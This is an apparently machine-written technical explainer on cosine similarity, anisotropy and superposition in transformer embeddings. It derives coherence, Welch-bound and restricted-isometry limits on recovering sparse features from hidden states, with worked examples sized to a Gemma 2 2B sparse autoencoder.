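# Anisotropy and cosine similarity in trained transformer embeddings, and what they mean for recovering features from superposition

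## Embeddings, feature directions and the question of angles

A transformer language model represents each piece of its input text as a vector, a long list of numbers that it revises layer by layer and then uses to score possible next words. The angle between two vectors is easy to measure, and researchers who measured these angles found that the vectors often cluster around one shared direction, a condition called anisotropy. Interpretability researchers, who study what a model's internal numbers mean, rely on a theory called superposition. It holds that a model can store far more features (properties of the input, such as "written in French" or "mentions a dog") than it has dimensions, and that an observer can read those features back cleanly if their directions are nearly perpendicular. Vectors that cluster together do not look nearly perpendicular, but whether that is a problem for reading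 features back depends a good deal on which vectors the researchers measured.

### Vectors and cosines

A vector in d dimensions is a list of d numbers. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and the length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Doubling either vector leaves the cosine at 0.96, because cosine similarity depends only on direction.

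Two directions picked at random in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, unlike in a plane. To see why, we can rotate the space so that one unit vector lies along the first axis. Its cosine with a random unit vector is then the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, and every coordinate has the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d.

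*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the full distribution of the angle θ between two random directions in d dimensions. Its probability density is proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2), which is flat for d = 2 and becomes a narrow bell curve around 90 degrees as d grows. For d = 2,304, the width of a model discussed below, the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/48, or about 0.02. About 95% of random pairs then form an angle between 87.7 and 92.3 degrees, and even a cosine of 0.1 is almost five standard deviations from the mean of zero.

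Large collections do contain such outliers, though. A set of 16,384 random directions has about 134 million pairs, and the limit law that Cai and colleagues derive for the smallest angle gives a largest cosine of about 0.12 when d = 2,304. The largest cosine in a random set is therefore about six times the typical one, and measuring one gives little information about the other.

### The vectors inside a transformer

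*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a model processes a token (a word or a piece of one). The model first looks the token up in the token embedding matrix, which has one row of d numbers for each item in the vocabulary. That row is the token's starting vector. Each layer computes a result from the current vectors and adds it to them. The running total for one token at one layer is the hidden state. The output matrix also has one vector per vocabulary item, and an item's score as the next token is the dot product of its vector with the final hidden state.

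People use the word "embedding" both for the rows of the embedding matrix and for hidden states deep inside the model, which causes some confusion. Elhage and colleagues avoid using it for hidden states because a hidden state often carries information about tokens other than its own. They also point out that, leaving normalisation aside, the model would behave the same if one rotated the whole space along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. This rotation would change the vectors' coordinates but not the cosine similarities between them.

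Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 2,304 dimensions, 26 layers and a vocabulary of 256,128 items, according to *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025). Its token embedding matrix therefore holds about 590 million numbers. The newer Gemma 4 E4B has an output matrix of 262,144 rows of width 2,560, according to *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026). At that width, the cosine between two random vectors still has a standard deviation of 0.02. Some models use the same matrix for input and output tokens. The first Gemma models did this to save space, according to their developers' paper, *Gemma* (2024).

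### Superposition

Neither matrix lists the features that a model uses in between. The usual hypothesis about those is that each feature j has a direction w_j, a unit vector in the same d-dimensional space, and that a hidden state is a sum of the directions of whatever features are present:

h ≈ b + Σ x_j w_j

The coefficient x_j measures how strongly feature j is present, and b is an offset shared by all hidden states at that layer. The number of features, n, is larger than d, but only a few of the x_j are nonzero on any one input. The dictionary is the matrix W whose columns are the w_j.

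Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave this picture its current form in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They drew on the older mathematical fact that the number of directions that fit in a space with every pairwise cosine below a fixed small tolerance grows exponentially with the dimension. To test whether a network would use that room, they trained small networks to compress a list x of synthetic features into fewer dimensions, as h = Wx without an offset, and then rebuild the list. To rebuild it, the network took the dot product of h with every feature direction, added a learned constant to each, and applied a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

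With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network kept and the angles between them depended on how often the features occurred. When all five were usually present, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four features, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. A network without the ReLU never kept more features than it had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

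There is some evidence that real networks add features together. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) fed an image network pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The vectors for the two single pictures summed to roughly the vector for the combined one. Over ten further examples, the effect was statistically significant in the network's vectors and absent in the raw pixels. This supports the formula's assumption that features add, but does not establish how many features there are or what angles they make. The formula also has known exceptions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses days of the week and months of the year, which some language models lay out on circles in two-dimensional subspaces. A single direction per feature does not obviously describe them.

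To recover x from h means to work backwards: given the hidden state, the offset and the dictionary, find which features are active and how strongly. Ordinary algebra cannot do this, because there are d equations and n unknowns, and infinitely many lists x fit them. What can single out one answer is the knowledge that x is sparse. The simplest method takes the dot product of h − b with the direction of the feature in question:

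w_i · (h − b) = x_i + Σ_{j≠i} x_j (w_i · w_j)

The sum on the right is the interference. Since the directions have unit length, each w_i · w_j is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If all the cosines were zero, the dot product would equal x_i exactly, but they cannot all be zero when n is larger than d.

How well recovery has to work depends partly on how it is defined. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues minimise the squared error in the values of x. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the readout identify the correct set of active features, a criterion that is easier to prove theorems about.

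### Three directions in a plane

The smallest useful example has n = 3 and d = 2. Place three unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another:

w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (−1/2, √3/2), w_3 = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Each pair of the three directions has cosine −1/2, which is far from orthogonal, but the largest absolute cosine among any three directions in a plane is at least 1/2. Ivanitskiy and colleagues treat the three directions as red, green and blue, so a colour is a list of three nonnegative amounts, and the plane has to represent all three.

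Suppose at most two amounts are above zero. The three vectors divide the plane into three sectors, and a point inside a sector can be written in exactly one way as a nonnegative combination of the two vectors that border the sector. It is not a nonnegative combination of any other pair. So h determines x, and we can recover x by finding the sector that contains h and solving two equations in two unknowns.

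This fails when all three amounts can be nonzero. The vectors sum to zero, so adding the same amount of all three colours doesn't change h. For example, the dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and the salmon (1, 2/3, 2/3) both map to the point (1/3, 0). In the extreme case, which Shi and colleagues work through, three equal amounts map to the origin, as does an input with no active features. No decoder can tell those two inputs apart, because h is the same for both.

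Recovery also requires the coefficients to be nonnegative. If they could be negative, (−1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) would both give h = (−1, 0), so h would not always determine the coefficients even with at most two active features.

A simple readout can fail where a better one succeeds. For example, the sector method recovers x = (1, 0.4, 0) exactly. The dot products of h with the three directions are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, which a ReLU turns into 0.8, 0 and 0, so this readout misses the second feature even though h still determines it. With a single active feature, the same ReLU readout is exact because all the interference is negative. Whether a set of angles permits recovery thus depends on how many features are active at once, what values they may take, and the decoder. In higher dimensions, the standard guarantees start from the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two columns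 of W.

### How a sparse autoencoder estimates the directions

W was known in the plane example, but in a trained model researchers have to estimate it from hidden states. Their most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small separate network with one hidden layer that is much wider than d.

Training starts from a large collection of hidden states, which a researcher gathers by running text through the model and saving the vectors at one layer. For each saved h, the encoder half of the autoencoder multiplies it by a matrix, adds a constant to each entry and applies a ReLU or a similar function. This gives one activity z_j per unit, most of them zero. The decoder half then builds a reconstruction

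ĥ = c + Σ z_j ŵ_j

where ŵ_j is the decoder direction of unit j. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the squared distance between h and ĥ small while a penalty holds down the activity of the units. (Some versions keep only a fixed number of the most active units instead.) The decoder directions have unit length. Otherwise the network could dodge the penalty by shrinking every z_j and lengthening the corresponding direction.

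The reconstruction has the same form as the superposition formula, with c in place of b, z_j in place of x_j and ŵ_j in place of w_j. This shared form is the only argument for reading a decoder direction as an estimate of a feature direction. The idea is older than current language models, and Klindt and colleagues trace it to work on word vectors. In 2015, for example, Faruqui and colleagues rewrote word vectors as sparse codes, and people's accuracy at spotting the word that did not belong in a group rose from 57% to 71%.

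It is still only an estimate. The researcher chooses the number of units, so it is not a count of the model's features. Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 autoencoders, covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B, and Shi and colleagues note its developers' caution that many of the units probably overlap. A low reconstruction error also does not show that the directions are correct. The survey cites an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. This is a particular problem for measuring angles, because random directions are already nearly orthogonal, and a decoder that had learned very little could therefore look ideal.

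### Three families of vectors

Hidden states, token vectors and decoder directions all lie in the same d-dimensional space, so it is easy to measure one type of vector and draw a conclusion about another.

A transformer produces a hidden state for every token at every layer, so a researcher can collect as many as storage allows. The angles between them depend on the input text. Under the superposition formula, a hidden state is a sum of several feature directions plus the offset, so it is not itself a column of W.

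The rows of the token matrices are weights, so their number is fixed and they do not depend on the choice of text. It is debatable whether they count as feature directions. Shi and colleagues describe a study of how loss falls with model width. The study treats every token as a feature and so takes the output matrix as the dictionary. Older work on word vectors, which Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite, suggests that tokens are not single features. It found that the vector for "tie" was a mixture of more basic directions, some close to words for clothing and others to words for competition results. If token rows are also mixtures, they are more like hidden states than like columns of W.

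Decoder directions are also weights, but they belong to the autoencoder, not the language model. They are the only one of these families produced to estimate W.

As far as angles go, recovery theory makes demands only on the dictionary. It sets no limit on the cosine between two hidden states.

The apparent conflict comes from comparing results about different families of vectors. Measurements on many trained transformers show that hidden states lie in what researchers call a narrow cone, with nearly all vectors at a small angle to one shared direction. Token vectors are also unevenly spread. Elhage and colleagues (2021) found that those of their wider models occupy a fairly small fraction of the dimensions. But recovering features from superposition seems to need feature directions that are close to orthogonal. If the feature directions themselves lay in a cone, with cosine 0.5 between every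 pair, and a feature and ten others were active at strength 1, a dot product with that feature's direction would return 1 from the feature and 5 from the others. With random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the ten contributions would mostly cancel, leaving an error of around 0.07.

Determining whether real models are in that position takes several steps. The first is to establish how large the cosines in W can be, for a given number of active features, before recovery fails. Without that limit, there is no way to judge whether a measured cosine of 0.1 or 0.5 is too large. The next step is to measure the cosines for each family separately and compare them with those of random vectors. Only then does it make sense to ask what a cone among hidden states implies about W. It implies less than it may seem to, because a large offset b would produce a cone by itself. The most direct check is to attempt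 recovery on inputs whose active features are known in advance and count the errors.

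## Cosine limits that guarantee recovery of every sparse input

Suppose that W is known and that the superposition formula holds exactly, so that h − b = Wx with at most k nonzero entries in x. The strictest form of recovery requires h to determine x whichever features are active and however strong they are. In the early 2000s, signal processing researchers worked out how small the cosines between the columns of W must be to guarantee this. They typically wanted to split a signal into brief impulses and steady sinusoids, but the algebra is the same.

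Their results assume W is known, which Klindt and colleagues call unrealistic for neural networks. The limits below therefore apply to a candidate dictionary and do not account for any error in it.

### When two sparse inputs share a hidden state

A set of columns is linearly dependent if some combination of them, with coefficients that are not all zero, adds up to the zero vector. The spark of W is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns. For the three directions at 120 degrees in the plane, the spark is 3 because no two of them are dependent, but all three sum to zero.

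The hidden state h determines every input with at most k active features if and only if k is less than half the spark of W. Suppose two different inputs x and y, each with at most k active features, give the same hidden state. Then W(x − y) = 0, and x − y has at most 2k nonzero entries, so some set of at most 2k columns of W is linearly dependent. Conversely, if some set of at most 2k columns is dependent, we can write the dependence as an equation with at most k terms on each side, and the two sides give different inputs with the same hidden state.

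In the plane, that allows only k = 1. The previous section's sector method handled two active features, but only because it required nonnegative coefficients. The guarantees in this section allow coefficients of either sign, so their cosine limits are stricter than necessary for features that can only be present or absent.

The spark can be very large. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, note that a matrix of independent Gaussian entries has spark d + 1 with probability 1. With 2,304 dimensions, this means that no two inputs with up to 1,152 active features each have the same hidden state. Nobody can use this guarantee for a trained matrix, because finding the spark requires a search through subsets of columns. The spark also doesn't measure how far apart hidden states are, so two inputs count as distinct even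 if their hidden states differ by only a millionth.

### The coherence theorem

The mutual coherence μ is the largest absolute cosine between two different columns. It is easy to compute and gives a lower bound on the spark.

1. Take any dependent set of p columns, so that Σ z_j w_j = 0, and let z_i be the coefficient with the largest absolute value.
2. Take the dot product of both sides with w_i. Since w_i has unit length, z_i + Σ_{j≠i} z_j (w_i · w_j) = 0.
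3. Each of the p − 1 terms in the sum has absolute value at most μ|z_i|. Hence |z_i| ≤ (p − 1)μ|z_i|, which means p ≥ 1 + 1/μ.
4. This holds for every dependent set, including the smallest, so the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. Any k below half of that is safe.

The result is the coherence theorem. If

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

then no two inputs with at most k active features share a hidden state. For someone with a measured cosine in hand, it is handier to turn the condition round: to guarantee k, the largest cosine must be below 1/(2k − 1). That is 0.33 for two active features, 0.11 for five and 0.053 for ten, or angles of at least about 71, 84 and 87 degrees.

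According to *Sparsity Gap* (2010), Donoho and Huo proved the theorem for dictionaries made of two orthonormal bases, and Gribonval and Nielsen extended it to every dictionary. The argument that uses the spark comes from Donoho and Elad's *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (2003).

### Two algorithms that find the answer

The same condition that makes x unique also lets two practical algorithms find it without trying every set of k columns.

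Basis pursuit finds the list x with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that satisfy Wx = h − b. This is a linear programme, which fast solvers can handle. If x is the true input and x + e is any other solution, both give the same hidden state, so We = 0. Let E be the sum of the absolute values of e. The dot product argument from step 2 gives |e_i| ≤ μ(E − |e_i|), so no entry of e can account for more than a fraction μ/(1 + μ) of E. The k positions where x is active therefore account for less than half of E whenever k < ½(1 + 1/μ). Switching from x to x + e lowers the sum of absolute values by at most the part of E on those positions and raises it by the rest of E, which is larger, so x has the smallest sum and basis pursuit recovers it.

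Orthogonal matching pursuit recovers the features one at a time. It takes the dot product of h − b with every column, selects the column with the largest absolute value, fits the selected columns to h − b by least squares, subtracts the fit and repeats on what is left. Let x_1 be the coefficient of the strongest active feature. This feature's dot product with h − b is at least |x_1|(1 − (k − 1)μ) in absolute value, because each of the other k − 1 active features can reduce it by at most μ|x_1|. An inactive feature's dot product is at most |x_1|kμ in absolute value. The algorithm must select an active feature if the first bound is larger than the second, which again holds when k < ½(1 + 1/μ). What remains after the subtraction is still a combination of the k active columns, so the same argument applies to every later step, and the algorithm finishes after k steps.

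Tropp (2004) proved in *Greed is Good* that both algorithms succeed under this condition and that no weaker condition on μ alone guarantees success. The proof of the second point uses d + 1 directions spread as evenly as possible in d dimensions, for which recovery fails at the first value of k above the limit. The three directions in the plane are the smallest case, where μ = ½ guarantees recovery for k = 1 and recovery fails for k = 2.

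Real hidden states will not match the formula exactly. Tropp points out that a vector picked at random has no exact representation with fewer than d columns. *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* (Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov, 2006) showed that recovery can still be stable under noise if the input is sparse enough and the dictionary has favourable structure. For orthogonal matching pursuit, Tropp shows that if kμ is at most 1/3, the reconstruction error with k features is at most √(1 + 6k) times the smallest error that any k features could achieve. For k = 2 that factor is about 3.6. This bounds the error in reconstructing h, but does not guarantee that the algorithm chooses the right features.

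### The Welch bound

How small can μ be when n is larger than d? The limit follows from the Gram matrix, the n × n table of all dot products between columns. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n. At most d of them are nonzero, because the columns live in d dimensions. The sum of their squares is smallest when all d are equal to n/d, which gives n²/d. That sum also equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in the table. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal and dividing by the n(n − 1) remaining entries, we find that the average squared cosine is at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). The largest cosine cannot be smaller than the root of the average square, so

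μ ≥ √((n − d)/(d(n − 1)))

This is the Welch bound. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call it the Welch–Rankin bound, after papers by Rankin in 1955 and Welch in 1974.

The derivation also shows that a set of directions reaches the bound exactly when all the cosines have the same absolute value and all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal. Such a set is called an equiangular tight frame. The three directions in the plane are an example.

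Equiangular tight frames exist only for certain sizes. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use a 1973 result by Lemmens and Seidel that, in real space, 1/μ must be an odd integer when n is larger than d + 1 and not equal to 2d. For most choices of d and n, the value of μ given by the Welch bound does not meet this condition, so every dictionary has a larger μ.

When n is much larger than d, the bound is close to 1/√d, so the coherence theorem cannot guarantee recovery of inputs with much more than ½√d active features. Quadrupling the width of a model only doubles this limit.

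### The largest cosine among random directions

Random directions are a natural comparison. As the previous section showed, the cosine between two of them has a standard deviation of 1/√d. The chance that its absolute value exceeds t is at most 2exp(−dt²/2). There are about n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs above t is at most n²exp(−dt²/2). Setting this equal to 1 and solving for t gives

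μ ≈ √(4 ln n / d)

This estimate slightly overstates the largest cosine because the tail bound is loose. It has the same form as the result Bruckstein and colleagues report, in which the coherence of large random matrices scales as the square root of a logarithm divided by d.

Random directions do worse than the Welch bound only because a few pairs have unusually large cosines, and these pairs produce the logarithm in μ. The root-mean-square cosine of random directions is 1/√d, and the derivation above shows that no arrangement can get it below √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))), which is nearly the same when n is several times d.

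### The restricted isometry property

Coherence compares columns two at a time. The restricted isometry constant, which Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, introduced, concerns whole sets of columns. It is the smallest number δ_k such that

(1 − δ_k)‖c‖² ≤ ‖Σ c_j w_j‖² ≤ (1 + δ_k)‖c‖²

for every set of at most k columns and every choice of coefficients c, where ‖·‖ is length. If δ_k is small, any k columns behave almost like perpendicular ones. If δ_2k is below 1, no combination of 2k columns can vanish, and inputs with k active features are unique.

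Efficient recovery needs a little more. Candes and Tao first proved that basis pursuit works under a condition on sets of up to 3k columns. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, credits a simpler condition to a 2008 paper by Candès: recovery by basis pursuit succeeds, and is stable under noise, if

δ_2k < √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414

Coherence gives an upper bound on δ_k. For a chosen set of k columns, the ratio of ‖Σ c_j w_j‖² to ‖c‖² lies between the smallest and the largest eigenvalue of the k × k block of the Gram matrix that belongs to those columns. Gershgorin's theorem places every eigenvalue of a matrix within a certain distance of one of the diagonal entries, namely the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. Here the diagonal entries are 1 and each row has k − 1 other entries, none larger than μ. Every eigenvalue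 is therefore within (k − 1)μ of 1, and

δ_k ≤ (k − 1)μ

Putting this bound into the condition on δ_2k gives k < ½(1 + 0.414/μ), which is a weaker guarantee than the coherence theorem. The restricted isometry property is useful when δ_k is much smaller than (k − 1)μ. This is the case for random matrices, because Gershgorin's theorem gives a worst-case bound, in which the signs of the cosines in a row make them all add up. For random dictionaries, the number of active features that basis pursuit can recover grows like d/log(n/k) instead of √d. Klindt and colleagues rely on this kind of result when they argue that sparse coding can undo superposition.

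The constants in such results matter. For Gaussian matrices with half as many dimensions as columns, Candes and Tao proved recovery for k up to 0.00023n, in the limit of large matrices. At d = 2,304 and n = 4,608, that would be a single active feature. In their simulations, basis pursuit worked until about 17% of the coefficients were nonzero, which would be about 780 active features at the same size. They call their numerical bounds overly pessimistic, though simulations test only some of the possible inputs.

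The larger difficulty is that checking the property for a given weight matrix is infeasible. Guaranteeing recovery this way for even k = 4 with 16,384 columns would require computing δ_8, which involves about 10²⁹ sets of eight columns. At a billion sets per second, the computation would take about four trillion years. No known method avoids this kind of search for a general matrix. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that the null space property, the exact condition for basis pursuit to work, is also difficult to verify. Theorems about random matrices don't establish that a trained matrix has the property, because they give the probability that a randomly drawn matrix has it, and trained weights are not drawn at random.

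Computing coherence, by contrast, takes one matrix multiplication. For 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, this requires about 3 × 10¹¹ individual multiplications, which take seconds on a modern graphics processor. The full table of cosines fits in about a gigabyte. A single large cosine can also rule out the restricted isometry condition, because the Gram matrix of two columns with cosine c has eigenvalues 1 + c and 1 − c, so δ_2k is at least |c|. Measured cosines can confirm the condition only for very small k.

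### An example with 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions

These numbers are the size of one of the Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. With d = 2,304 and n = 16,384, the Welch bound is

√(14,080 / (2,304 × 16,383)) ≈ 0.0193

The reciprocal is 51.8, so the coherence theorem requires k < ½(1 + 51.8) = 26.4 and can guarantee recovery for at most 26 active features with any dictionary of this size. No dictionary of this size reaches the bound, because that would require an equiangular tight frame, and none exists when the reciprocal is not an odd integer. To guarantee 26, a dictionary would need a largest cosine between 0.0193 and 1/51 ≈ 0.0196.

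For random directions, ln 16,384 is 9.70, and the approximation gives

μ ≈ √(4 × 9.70 / 2,304) ≈ 0.130

Then ½(1 + 7.7) = 4.35, so recovery is guaranteed up to k = 4. The limit law of Cai and colleagues gives a more exact value, 0.12, which leads to the same k.

Now suppose we replace two of these random directions with a pair whose cosine is 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees), and no other cosine changes much. The coherence is now 0.5, and ½(1 + 2) = 1.5, so the guarantee falls to k = 1.

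| Dictionary | Largest cosine μ | ½(1 + 1/μ) | Guaranteed k, coherence theorem | Guaranteed k, δ_2k bounded by Gershgorin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the Welch bound | 0.0193 | 26.4 | 26 | 11 |
| Random directions | 0.130 | 4.35 | 4 | 2 |
| Random, with one pair at 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | none |

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the "none" in the last row shows. With one active feature, recovery only requires that no two columns lie on the same line, but δ_2 is 0.5, above the 0.414 limit.

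Even the best row of the table gives only a modest guarantee. If 50 features are active at once, the coherence theorem cannot guarantee recovery for any arrangement of 16,384 directions in this space, so failing its condition would not distinguish a badly arranged dictionary from an ideal one.

### What a failed guarantee means

When k exceeds the limit, the theorem no longer guarantees recovery of every support (set of k active features). Every support may still be recoverable. If some are not, they may be very rare.

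Recovery failures can depend on a very specific choice of columns. For example, one classical dictionary consists of 2,304 impulses, each with a single nonzero entry, and 2,304 complex sinusoids. (The theory is the same for complex numbers.) Every impulse has a cosine of exactly 1/48 in absolute value with every sinusoid, and all other cosines are zero. The coherence theorem guarantees recovery up to k = 24. Tropp's sharper condition, which uses the fact that the dictionary consists of two orthonormal bases, raises this to 43, and a bound on the spark by Gribonval and Nielsen gives uniqueness up to 47. At k = 48, recovery can fail because 48 impulses spaced 48 positions apart add up to the same vector as 48 evenly spaced sinusoids. This failure depends on the perfect spacing, which a random choice of 48 columns would practically never produce.

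In the example with one pair at cosine 0.5, only inputs that activate a member of the pair can lose their guarantee. Orthogonal matching pursuit compares columns only with the active ones, so if neither member is active, the 0.5 cosine doesn't affect the calculation and the old guarantee of k = 4 still holds. About one in 2,048 of the possible sets of four features includes a member of the pair.

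The remaining sets may be recoverable too. Tropp gives a test for an individual support, the exact recovery condition. Approximate each inactive column as closely as possible by a combination of the active ones, and add up the absolute values of the coefficients. If the total is below 1 for every inactive column, both algorithms recover every input with that support. The total is never more than

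(sum of the inactive column's absolute cosines with the active columns) / (1 − largest such sum between one active column and the others)

as long as the denominator is positive. With two active features, one of them from the pair, this is at most (0.5 + 0.13)/(1 − 0.13) ≈ 0.72. With both members of the pair active, it is at most 0.26/(1 − 0.5) = 0.52. So both algorithms recover every input with two active features, even though the coherence theorem guarantees only one. Unlike the restricted isometry constant, the exact recovery condition is cheap to check for any one support, which makes it practical for the sets of features that actually occur together.

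Tropp calls coherence a "blunt instrument" because it depends only on the most extreme pair. A somewhat finer measure, the cumulative coherence μ₁(m), is the largest total of absolute cosines between one column and m others. Recovery is guaranteed if μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) is below 1. Tropp's example is an infinite sequence of directions in which neighbours have cosine 1/5, directions two apart have cosine 1/25, and so on. Coherence guarantees recovery of only two active features here, but the total for any column stays below ½, so any finite number of them is recoverable. Cumulative coherence helps when each column has a few close neighbours and the rest of its cosines are tiny. It does not help with the pair at 0.5, where μ₁(1) + μ₁(2) is about 1.13.

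However, the figure of one in 2,048 assumes that all sets of four features are equally likely, which isn't true of real text. Vompa notes that features that tend to occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. If the two features in the close pair are common, far more than one input in 2,048 will involve them. Estimating how often recovery fails in practice therefore requires the angles between features and assumptions about which features are active together.

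## Weaker limits for typical inputs and simple readouts

The guarantees in the previous section cover every support, including those that never occur in real text, and they assume a decoder as elaborate as basis pursuit or orthogonal matching pursuit. But a researcher may accept failure on one support in a million, and many readouts take only one step. A linear probe takes the dot product of the hidden state with a direction fitted to detect one property, then compares the result with a threshold. A neuron in the model's next layer does much the same, as does each encoder unit in a standard sparse autoencoder.

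Accepting rare failures raises the number of features that can be active at once, and restricting the decoder to one step lowers it.

### Interference from a random set of features

A one-step readout of feature i returns x_i + I_i, where

I_i = Σ_{j≠i} x_j⟨w_i, w_j⟩

is the interference. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every active feature have strength 1, so that a threshold of 0.5 classifies feature i correctly whenever |I_i| is below 0.5. Let each feature be active independently with probability p = k/n, which makes k the average number of active features. The term for feature j then has mean p⟨w_i, w_j⟩ and variance p(1 − p)⟨w_i, w_j⟩². The variances of independent terms add, and p is small, so

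Var(I_i) ≈ p Σ_{j≠i} ⟨w_i, w_j⟩² ≈ k × (mean squared cosine between w_i and the other directions)

The mean of I_i is k times the average cosine. It is the same for every input, so the decoder can subtract it, and only the variation around it causes errors. A cosine shared by all pairs still adds to that variation, because the number of active features changes from input to input. If every cosine were 0.5, the variance of I_i would be k/4.

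For random directions the mean squared cosine is 1/d, so the interference has standard deviation √(k/d), which sets its size on typical inputs. It grows with √k instead of k because contributions of opposite sign mostly cancel. In the worst case, the active features are the k whose cosines with w_i are largest and share a sign, so nothing cancels and the only general limit on |I_i| is kμ.

In the previous section's example of 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, one pair at cosine 0.5 cut the coherence guarantee from k = 4 to k = 1. But the sum of squared cosines rises only from about 7.1 to 7.4 for the two features in that pair, and barely changes for the others. If 19 random features are active, exactly one of the pair is active on about one input in 430. The inactive one's reading is then close to 0.5 and is wrong about half the time.

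Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, derive the exact distribution of all n readings for a dictionary with random Gaussian entries and a random support of k features. Once we fix the length of the hidden state, the readings of the inactive features are independent normal variables with variance close to k/d. In the running example with 50 active features, the standard deviation is 0.15, so about six inactive features have readings above 0.5 on a typical input, while at least one active feature falls below 0.5 on only about 1.5% of inputs. With 100 active features, there are about 130 false positives, more than the number of active features.

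Inactive features far outnumber active ones, so a higher threshold helps. At k = 50, raising it to 0.6 cuts false positives to about 0.4 per input, but the readout then misses an active feature on roughly one input in seven.

### Guarantees for random and fixed supports

Ivanitskiy and colleagues turn this variance into a theorem. Their features are binary, each is active independently with probability p, and the readout is ReLU(WᵀWx + b). It succeeds if its output is positive for exactly the active features. For unit directions, they choose

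b_i = −½ − p Σ_{j≠i} ⟨w_i, w_j⟩

which combines a threshold of 0.5 with the average interference. The readout then recovers the support with probability at least 1 − η if

p ≤ (1/‖W‖²) × (1/(8 ln(2n/η)) − μ/6)

Here ‖W‖² is the largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix. It is at least n/d, and it equals n/d when all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal. W is then called a tight frame. For a tight frame with coherence well below 1/log n, the condition allows up to order d/log n active features on average.

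The coherence stays in the formula because the proof uses Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the probability of a large sum using its variance and the size of its largest possible term. In the running example with η = 0.01, the first term in the brackets is 0.0083, so μ must be below 0.05. A tight frame at the Welch bound would qualify, with an average of just under 12 active features. Random directions have a largest cosine of about 0.12, so the theorem gives them no guarantee.

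Vompa does cover random directions, by putting the randomness in the dictionary instead of the support. Fix any support of k features, with coefficients no larger than 1 in absolute value, and draw the directions independently and uniformly. The chance that |I_i| reaches a tolerance ε is then at most 2exp(−dε²/2k). Adding this up over all n features gives a sufficient dimension, when there is no noise, of

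d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/η)

which is of order k log n. With ε = 0.5, η = 0.01 and n = 16,384, the right-hand side is about 120k, so 2,304 dimensions are enough for k = 19. This is slightly cautious. With the tail of a normal distribution in place of the exponential bound, the same calculation gives k = 23. Vompa ran 40,000 simulated trials for each of many combinations of k, n and d, and the normal approximation came close to the observed failure rates when failures were rare.

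The bound for a threshold of 0.5 can't be improved much. When k and n/k are both very large, Li and colleagues' theorem, applied to single features, puts a sharp boundary at d = 8k ln n. Recovery of the whole support almost always succeeds above this boundary and almost always fails below it. Vompa's formula has the same factor of 8 at ε = 0.5. But a better threshold lowers the boundary, for example from 32k ln k to 18k ln k when n = k⁴.

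The figure of 19 depends heavily on every active feature having a strength close to 1. To separate a feature of strength 0.2 from the inactive ones, the tolerance can be at most about 0.1, and Vompa's bound then requires 3,000 dimensions even with a single active feature.

A trained model has one dictionary and many supports, which is the reverse of Vompa's setup. This makes little difference for random dictionaries, because if each support fails for at most 1% of dictionaries, then dictionaries fail on at most 1% of supports on average. But this argument requires that the supports do not depend on the dictionary's directions.

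### One-step readouts that must handle every support

Ivanitskiy and colleagues also give an exact test for whether ReLU(WᵀWx + b) can recover every support of up to k binary features. For each feature i, the test takes the cosines between its direction and all the others, sums the k largest positive ones, and adds the sum of the absolute values of the k − 1 most negative ones. A suitable b exists if and only if this total is below 1 for every i. The first sum is the highest reading that feature i can have when inactive, and 1 minus the second is the lowest it can have when active, so a threshold fits between them only if the total is below 1. Unlike checking the restricted isometry property, this test takes little computation, because it only requires sorting each row of the Gram matrix.

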